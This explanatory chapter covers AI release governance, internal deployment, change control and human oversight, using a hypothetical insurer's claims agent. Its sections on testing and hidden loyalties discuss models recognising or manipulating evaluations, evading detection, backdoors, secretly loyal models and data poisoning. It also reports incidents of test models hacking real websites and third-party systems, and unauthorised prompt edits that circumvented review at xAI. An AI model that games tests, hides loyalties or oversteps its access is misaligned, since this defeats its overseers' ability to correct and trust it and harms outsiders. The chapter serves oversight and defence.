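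Capability tests show which tier a model belongs in. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because the same model may later do more with better tools and prompting. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

Separate tests of safeguards check whether filters, refusals and monitoring hold up against people who try to get round them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes separate Safeguards Reports for this purpose. The separation makes sense because a filter can fail after release while the system's dangerous capability remains.

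The insurer can test its agent on recorded calls. If the agent handles 300 calls without an error, the insurer can be fairly confident that the agent's error rate on similar calls is below 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would do this only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If only three of the calls were about hail, though, the insurer has learned almost nothing about how the agent handles hail calls. The insurer also needs to test the safeguards by checking whether the agent passes a distressed caller to a human, whether a supervisor can switch it off, and whether a caller can talk it into revealing someone else's policy.

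The last document is a risk assessment. It should describe what could go wrong, who would be harmed, how much risk remains after the safeguards, and why the company accepts that risk. OpenAI's written justifications also include foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, and other companies should do the same. If the insurer writes that it accepts a certain error rate as long as an adjuster reads every refusal, a later manager who wants to cut the number of adjusters can see what else has to change.

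A company can release a system to everyone, release it to some customers first, keep it for internal use, send it back for more work, or refuse it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic chose to keep internal. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (30 November 2026), Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

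When the decision-maker goes against the advice, the record should contain the objection in the objector's own words, the decision-maker's reasons, any conditions, and a date on which the approval lapses unless someone renews it. Without that date, an exception made for a busy week can easily become permanent.

### Who advises and who decides at the largest developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

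The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when "marginal risk" is a major part of the case for going ahead. In a marginal risk argument, Anthropic accepts that AI systems like its own may be dangerous but says that its systems add relatively little to the danger from everyone else's.

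OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

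In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named committees, rather than individuals, to review and approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. One such committee was the company's AGI Safety Council. Google has since revised the framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | The insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Internal experts | Staff who test capabilities and safeguards | Head of motor claims |
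| Advises | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Chief risk officer, legal |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI leadership | Chief operating officer |
| Board's part | Hears afterwards; must approve if marginal risk is a major reason | A committee oversees | Risk committee hears of the decision and any unresolved objection |

OpenAI's advisers have no veto, since the leadership can reject their recommendations. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer appears to have one, because the officer and the chief executive make the decision together. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and the officer, as an employee, may find it hard to keep opposing the chief executive.

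There is a case for giving advisers no veto. Someone who can only say no may give too little thought to the downsides of refusing, and one decision-maker is easier to hold to account than several. The arrangement works only if the advisers are well informed and the decision-maker finds it uncomfortable to overrule them. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported, citing a Financial Times story, that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Such a reorganisation matters because an advisory group can judge only what the testers bring to it.

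### A lighter process for a company that buys its AI

Most companies can make this decision without an advisory group or a 100-page report. For a low-risk system, such as a tool that drafts marketing emails, the owner could approve it alone after confirming that it cannot reach customer records or spend money. For a medium-risk system, one competent person from outside the team should also read the test results and approve it.

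The claims agent should get a fuller review, but a two-page document and one meeting might be enough. The head of motor claims would write the document, and the chief operating officer would read it along with ten transcripts of the agent's worst calls, which are harder to dismiss than an average score. The vendor's test results are worth asking for, but they cover the product in general and can't show how it handles this insurer's policy wording.

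The insurer would learn more from a trial than from further paperwork. For a month, the agent could work on real claims without speaking to callers or affecting any outcome, while staff decide the same claims as usual. It could then take calls in one state. Travelers' assistant similarly covered eight states before it went nationwide.

The insurer should decide before the trial begins when to stop it, for example if more than two of the first 200 recommended refusals are wrong. People who have spent a year on a project can explain away almost any single error once they have seen it.

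### Internal use needs its own decision

A developer's staff usually get a new model before customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

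Some models are never released outside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an internal model that Axios had covered and that Anthropic calls Model 2. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. A company that reviewed only its public releases would never review a model like this.

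The same model can also be riskier inside the company than outside it, for three reasons given in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Internal versions often have weaker safeguards, and some comply with any request because researchers need them to. Staff can change a system's instructions or connect it to other systems. The work is also more sensitive, since an internal agent may edit the company's code or start a training run, which no customer's chatbot can do.

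Anthropic's policy also describes the danger that an AI system its developer relies on heavily could manipulate how the next model is trained, or the evidence that people use to judge whether that model is safe. If the developer waited until public release to review such a system, it could be too late to prevent this.

Safeguards sometimes lapse inside companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Testing a model can also expose outsiders to it. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic ran evaluations in which a model had unintended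 internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. The company noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

#### How the rules miss it

Kwon and Casper examined the main European and American rules on frontier AI, including one federal bill, as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps.

California and New York both address internal use in their laws but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, so it is unclear which uses the laws cover. AI rules also assume that a company finishes a product and then releases it, whereas staff may retrain and reconnect an internal system every week. Customers, journalists and researchers notice what a public model does, but a regulator may not know that an internal one exists.

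Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about the wording. They reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the US and the EU and concluded that, in most cases, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. The two analyses are compatible. A regulator might well have the power to ask about an internal model but no reason to, because nobody outside the company has heard of it.

The developers' own frameworks leave gaps too. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internally deployed models only "in some cases", and then only to the risk that a model gets round its oversight mechanisms. Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to that process. But if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, its policy allows up to 30 days to publish an analysis.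 Outsiders may therefore learn of the risk after staff have been using the model for weeks.

#### What an internal decision could look like

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developers do not want, before using them internally. They also recommend that developers limit access according to need, and set up a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it. Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report, including an argument that the model is safe to deploy, whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

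Researchers could reasonably object that they need early access to find a model's faults, and that a full review of every experimental version would halt their work. Their employer also knows who they are, which isn't true of members of the public.

A company could meet this objection by basing the decision on what the system is permitted to do. A dozen researchers querying a new model on an isolated computer would need little more than a log and a named owner. An agent that can edit training code would need a full release decision, and so would any later expansion of its permissions. This approach would also handle constant retraining better than reviews on fixed dates, as long as the company still retests the model when its abilities jump.

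Ordinary companies can make the same mistake in a milder form. Suppose the insurer decides the agent is not ready to talk to callers but lets adjusters use it to draft refusals. The company might call that internal use and skip the review, although the agent's errors would still harm customers.

### How much weight test results can bear

Good test results are reassuring only if a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may not. Anthropic's policy says that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, so the company does not guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case that its models will not commit sabotage. Its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

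According to thezvi, the report argues that such awareness only partly undermines alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But he thinks it could undermine them considerably, especially when the model is dangerous.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Similarly, a shop assistant who suspects that a customer is an inspector may treat every customer equally well, but the inspector cannot tell whether the assistant does.

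Suppose testers run 1,000 cases and the model behaves well in all of them. By the same reasoning as for the insurer's 300 calls, they could be fairly confident that its true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in 900 of those cases, only 100 would show how it behaves when it does not suspect one, and 100 clean cases are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent. Even the 3 per cent figure assumes that those 100 cases resemble real use and that the model never suspected a test without showing it.

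Capability tests become less trustworthy as models improve, even though testing matters most for the more capable ones. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, one mark of a tier 2 model is that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model with that ability could hide it and be rated tier 1.

Anthropic has had a related difficulty with capability tests. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Evaluators can also judge the same risk differently. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July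 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Then, in November, Anthropic published two statements about the threshold within a day of each other. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, that it believed the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a stock market filing that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But whoever decides whether to release a model can no longer rely on that model's test scores alone.

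Events outside the planned tests may be just as informative. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low. In its documentation for the earlier Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Test results still belong in the decision. They are quite good at revealing that a model is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. The written assessment should therefore separate the reasons for thinking the system is safe that depend on the model behaving well from those that would hold even if it behaved badly, such as limited permissions and supervision after release. For example, if the insurer's agent cannot refuse a claim without an adjuster's signature, and the adjuster reads the file before signing, the insurer does not have to rely entirely on the agent's test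 scores.

### Will a company move its own thresholds?

A company that judges its own product has a reason to be lenient, because a delay costs it revenue and may let a rival get ahead, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a developer's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

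The clearest documented change is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

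Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

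The argument is serious, but every developer can make it, and if they all accept it, none of them stops. It also depends on how close the competition is, which the company judges for itself while having an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up a firm commitment in anticipation of a problem. Requiring the board and the trust to approve any case that relies heavily on marginal risk is a partial safeguard. A year earlier, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

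Smaller changes raise the same suspicion because of their timing:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, in the month it first deployed models with the matching safeguards | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier to come from users who bypassed its safeguards |
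| July 2026 | Specified that it would not count the AI research threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been | Steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration |

Each reason is plausible, but all three changes made the rules easier to satisfy, and the last took effect a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August Risk Report.

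Later events fit this pattern less well. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the revised threshold, though it could probably have kept arguing that it had not. It also kept Model 2 from the public and then paused general releases. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He is not a neutral source, and keeping a strong model internal can also help a company commercially, because its own researchers can use the model and its rivals cannot. But if Anthropic had cared only about avoiding its thresholds, it would not have announced that it had reached one.

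Companies must be able to change their thresholds, because some will turn out to be badly set, but they can keep each change separate from the release it would affect. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes what changed. A stricter rule would apply the old threshold to any model already in testing and the new one only to later models. The insurer could adopt this stricter rule. If the claims agent exceeds its agreed error rate in May, the head of motor claims may argue for a different rate, but the May version should still fail.

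## Making sure the running system is the one that was approved

A release decision covers one version of a system, with particular instructions, documents and permissions. The claims agent that takes calls three months later may differ from the approved one in any of these. Change control means making sure no one alters an approved system unnoticed, and sending large changes back for a new decision.

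### What can change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine how it responds. Changing them takes specialists and computing power. System instructions, also called the system prompt, are the text a company gives the model before each conversation, such as "never promise a payment date". Anyone with access can rewrite that text in a minute and affect every later conversation, so companies should guard it as carefully as the weights.

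| What changes | Example at the insurer | Main control | When to approve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The vendor retrains the model | Very few people can replace the file, and staff compare fingerprints | Always |
| Training data | The vendor adds recorded calls | A record of every source and every edit | When the vendor trains a model on the new data |
| System instructions | An engineer adds a line about hail | A second person reads the line before it goes live | When it could affect who gets paid |
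| Connected tools | The agent gains access to a weather service | A list of permitted tools | When a tool can send messages or alter records |
| Permissions | The agent may close claims as well as recommend decisions | Access that expires unless someone renews it | Whenever permissions increase |
| The vendor's updates | The vendor moves to a new model version | Notice in the contract, and the right to stay on the old version during tests | Every new version |

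Developers use looser wording for the last column. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment when it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. Its examples are further training that materially changes what a model can do, new internal uses that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. People have to judge what counts as material, and they may be doing so under time pressure.

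The insurer could replay the same 300 recorded calls after every change and require a new approval if the agent's decision differs on more than three of them. It should compare each new version with the last approved one. If it compared each version only with the version before it, twenty edits that each alter one decision could all pass without anyone approving the combined result.

### Access and a second approver

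The simplest protection is to let very few people make changes. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires more than one person to approve access to them, and logs that access in detail. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an older statement of the company's views, calls for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, with nobody having standing access to the most important systems. Anthropic compares this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and points to similar rules in food production, medical devices and finance.

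When an engineer writes a new line for the claims agent's instructions, software could show the old and new text side by side to a colleague who had no part in writing it, for a second approval. If the colleague approves, the software puts exactly that text into use. The engineer must have no other way to reach the live system. If she can also paste text straight onto the server, the company has to trust her not to bypass the approval.

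### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another about a baseball player's salary.

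VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. xAI wrote that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, which it said "was circumvented". It did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how the change got past the review.

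xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company had already had a warning. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change to the prompt.

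Less than two months after the promises, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks. xAI traced them to a code update on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison checked the prompts that xAI had published and found that they did not include this instruction, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that xAI published its prompts by hand and advised it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

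xAI did publish prompts, but the public could not rely on the published history to be complete. It is harder to judge whether the company kept its promise about review. It did not describe the July update as unauthorised, and a reviewer may have approved the code without realising that it would bring back an old instruction, which is easy to miss when reading only the edited lines. Testing the whole system with its instructions in place would have been more likely to catch the problem.

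xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, lists system prompts among the company's safeguards and commits it to role-based access with regular reviews. It does not specify who may change a prompt or mention a second approver. xAI may have stricter internal rules, but an outsider cannot confirm from this document that the check it promised in 2025 exists.

### What a fingerprint can prove

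A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing a single letter gives a completely different code. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The method is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

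Suppose the vendor installs the claims agent on the insurer's own servers in March. The model risk team tests it, calculates a fingerprint of the model file and adds it to the approval record. In June, an engineer recalculates the fingerprint from the file on the live server. If the two fingerprints match, the insurer is running the file it tested. If they differ, the file has changed, and the insurer should go back to the approved copy while someone finds out what happened. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was sabotage, a routine update or a damaged disk.

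Now suppose that in January someone at the vendor had added harmful examples to the training data. The model file that arrived in March already contained the fault, and the insurer's tests missed it. The fingerprints still match in June, but this proves only that the file is the same one that arrived in March, with the same fault.

The comparison also detects changes only in the files it covers. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's prompt and not the underlying model, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would have matched throughout the episode. The insurer should also fingerprint the instructions, policy documents and list of tools. It should store the approved fingerprints where people who can replace the files can't edit them.

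IAPS points out that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no reference fingerprint to compare them against. It adds that saving a full record of every step would probably overwhelm the developer's storage, and it suggests research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

A customer who uses a model over the internet has a different problem, because it never holds the model file. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all model text that passes between its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare, harmless glitch. These measures help Anthropic detect a swapped model, but its customers still have to trust its account of the result. An insurer in that position can replay its recorded calls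 every week, which may reveal a change in behaviour but cannot rule one out.

Fingerprints can also protect logs. If every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, rewriting an old entry breaks its match with the next one. To hide the edit, someone would have to recalculate every later entry, and a copy held by another department would still reveal the edit. IAPS also recommends storage that software can write to once and never overwrite. None of this helps if someone changed the system without logging it, or logged a false reason for the change.

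### Where the training data came from

Because a model can be faulty from the start, developers also need to know what data it was trained on. IAPS recommends recording the web address and date of each item collected from the internet, which model generated each piece of artificial data, and every filter or edit applied. Changes to a dataset should require more than one person's approval. Developers should be especially suspicious of data bought from outside suppliers, and IAPS wants research into ways for suppliers to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

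Screening training data for harmful content does not replace this work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) concludes that inspecting the content of data is insufficient by itself. Some harmful data looks innocent, and training sets are so large that even a very accurate filter can let through enough harmful data to affect a model. A stricter filter discards useful material and makes the model worse.

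Screening the data is still worthwhile, even though a clean result doesn't prove that the data is clean. In the experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), screening flagged harmful examples, though less precisely when they were more diluted, while tests of the finished models mostly found nothing. A developer that relied only on final tests would have given up the better of the two checks.

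Anthropic had been checking a representative sample of its later-stage training data against its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. By October it had stopped doing so routinely, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching. Stopping was sensible if those reviews are good. But a sample can easily miss something rare, so the lack of new findings is weak evidence against deliberate tampering.

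Records of where data came from are useful even when every filter fails. If a supplier turns out to have been compromised, the developer can look up which models learned from its data and withdraw or retrain them. Without the records, it would have to suspect every model. The insurer can keep similar records with almost no effort. If each policy document carries its source, date and the name of the person who loaded it, staff can find last year's hail wording in minutes.

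### Hidden loyalties

The IAPS report, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, is mainly about people who would change a model on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about sabotage, which ordinary tests usually reveal, than about subversion, which they divide into three kinds. Systematic political bias is fairly easy to find, since it appears whenever someone asks the right questions. A backdoor stays dormant until the model encounters a particular trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger and would look for ways to advance someone's interests in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

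They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They also name a fourth possible attacker, an AI system with its own goals that might tamper with its successor's training. They propose four defences: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and restricting and monitoring the model in use in case the first three have failed. They regard all four as seriously underdeveloped.

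A loyalty is secret if nobody discloses it. If a developer openly instructed its chatbot to favour the company's own products, customers could complain or leave. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such open loyalties, but secret ones are designed to escape these checks. Requiring a company to publish its model's instructions would not reveal a loyalty trained into the weights.

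The evidence for deliberate loyalties comes from experiments, and the nearest case in a released product is probably accidental. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of the model having information about who made it. The explanation is plausible, but someone could have produced the same behaviour on purpose. Good records of training and instructions would let a company show whether it was intended.

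### When the threat is an executive

Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the review that follows. Yet people who design access controls usually assume that senior staff are protecting the system from junior staff. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. None of those scandals involved AI, and junior engineers have more direct access to training than most executives do. Still, a chief executive might have someone switch off the controls that an engineer would have to get past to tamper with a model.

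In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) is most concerned about company leaders and state actors. Yet he argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than goals a model develops by accident. A loyalty has to benefit someone, and he counts only about 25 people who most need checking, or 500 to 2,000 including every insider with access to training. Testers can look for favouritism towards each of them. Models from rival developers are unlikely to share the same loyalty, so these models can check one another's work. Once a company catches the culprit, it can also shut that person out.

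He also expects an attacker to use AI systems as researchers for the technical work, so defenders could concentrate on monitoring what people ask those systems to do. But he writes that senior leaders, who worry him more than other attackers, can bypass monitoring. This defence would therefore work less well against them unless someone outside their control keeps the logs.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends access rules that apply to executives too. In practice, the chief executive's account should have no special powers over weights, training data or logs. The second approver should be someone whose pay and job do not depend on the person asking. Any override should automatically alert a board member, and an outside firm should keep a copy of the log. Employees who receive an improper order also need somewhere to report it. These measures cannot stop a chief executive who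 has the board's support, but they would force the executive to involve more people and leave more evidence.

Large customers can also check a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the US government has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, and that its agencies can and should test for such bias. A government has less reason to check whether a model is loyal to the government itself. An insurer lacks the staff and access to run such tests and would have to rely on tests run by others.

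### Who holds the keys

The table below shows one workable way for a developer to divide responsibilities. A person who can make a change should never be its only approver, and neither that person nor the approver should be able to alter the record of it.

| Power | Who holds it | Who else must agree | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit system instructions | Product engineers | An engineer from another team | Risk team reads a sample of edits |
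| Add or alter training data | Data team | Security reviewer | Internal auditors trace samples back to their source |
| Replace the live weights | Deployment engineers | Security officer, who compares fingerprints | Internal auditors |
| Grant access or permissions | Security team | The system's owner | Risk team, every three months |
| Override a control in an emergency | Chief executive or a named deputy | Head of security | Board's risk committee, within a day |
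| Delete log entries | Nobody | Not applicable | Outside firm compares its copy |

The insurer can combine several of these jobs. A claims systems engineer could edit the instructions with a colleague's approval, and a model risk analyst could compare fingerprints once a week. The vendor controls access to the weights and training data, so the insurer should ask who at the vendor can change them without anyone else's approval. If the vendor says nobody can, the insurer should ask to see the log of a recent change.

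By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of all its critical AI development, and to use AI to search them for signs of manipulation by insiders, including AI systems. This could catch patterns that no human reviewer would have time to find. It would also make whoever controls the records very powerful, so these records need an independent copy more than any other log does.

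### The cost in speed

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would significantly reduce productivity, and that this keeps companies from adopting them. Some measures also create security risks. For instance, splitting knowledge of the data filters among separate teams makes it harder for one insider to defeat every filter, but gives more power to the few people who understand the whole process.

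Anthropic has been trying to measure the burden of isolating its networks. In May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October, it had run real workloads in prototype environments to see how much they slowed people down, and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had put most of its effort into measuring productivity and had not focused on matching physical security, so the full burden is still unclear.

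Companies racing their competitors are under strong pressure to drop human approval, because waiting for people slows the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without any waiting, the same session would take about a fifth of the time, though not all of the waiting is for approvals, since people are sometimes away from their desks.

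Claude already writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and people at frontier companies review less than 0.01 per cent of what internal agents do. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers facing this volume either approve work without properly examining it or hand the review to more AI. A rule that a person must read every change would therefore fail at a frontier developer. People there still make the major decisions about whether to proceed, and the company could require human approval only for changes to weights, live instructions, permissions and logging. AI could review the rest, preferably with at least one model from another developer, because a copy of the model that wrote the code may share that model's faults.

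Most companies face a far smaller volume than this. If the insurer edits its agent's instructions twenty times a month and a second reader needs fifteen minutes for each edit, the control takes five hours a month. Without this check, one wrong sentence about hail could reach every caller until somebody noticed.

In an emergency, any engineer on duty should be able to return the agent to its last approved version without a second person, provided that version is still safe to run, because someone has already tested and approved it. New text should still need a second reader, even in an emergency.

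## Supervising systems in operation and responding to incidents

Change control can show that the insurer's phone lines are running the approved agent, but that agent can still give a caller a false answer or close the wrong claim. Someone therefore has to watch it at work and step in when necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. By "deliberate" they mean that the company assigns the job to particular people and trains them for it. Under this definition, an adjuster overhearing a wrong answer by chance does not count as oversight.

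### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor has to understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong and have enough control to correct it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a company creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns a similar idea into requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For systems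 that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometrics, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk insurance uses covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, so an agent that handles car claims would probably fall outside these rules. The insurer can still use them as a checklist, but it should add enough time for oversight, which neither article mentions.

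At the insurer, the supervisor on duty needs to see the transcript of a call as it happens, the policy clause the agent relied on, and how today's refusal rate compares with a normal day's. She needs to know motor claims well enough to recognise a wrong answer about hail. She can't follow forty calls at once, so the software should flag the doubtful ones. She already has the authority to pause the agent without asking anyone.

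She also needs a working stop control, and the insurer can confirm that it works only by using it. In January 2026, during a test at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a configuration error. According to Anthropic, the model tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into the systems of an unrelated third party. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version that was still in use.

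A company therefore has to know everywhere a system is running before it can stop it. It also has to decide how to halt the system safely. When the supervisor pauses the claims agent, callers in mid-conversation should reach a person, and half-finished claims should stay open. The insurer could practise this once a month at a quiet hour.

### Approving, watching and sampling

People can supervise an agent by approving each action before it takes effect, by watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by reading a sample of its work afterwards. The insurer can combine these by having an adjuster sign every refusal, a supervisor watch live calls, and an analyst in the model risk team read old transcripts every week.

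Approval is the only one of these methods in which a person checks each action before the agent takes it, but it takes the most labour. It makes sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as refusing a claim or sending out medical details. Live supervision covers more calls with fewer people, provided that supervisors can see a problem in time to act. Reading samples of calls comes too late to help the customers concerned, but it gives the reader time to think and can reveal a pattern that no single call would show.

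Gaube and colleagues call this last kind of work systemic oversight, because its purpose is to repair the system rather than the individual case. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI tool's report on one patient, while a safety officer looks for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy. They also describe compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

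#### How well people catch errors

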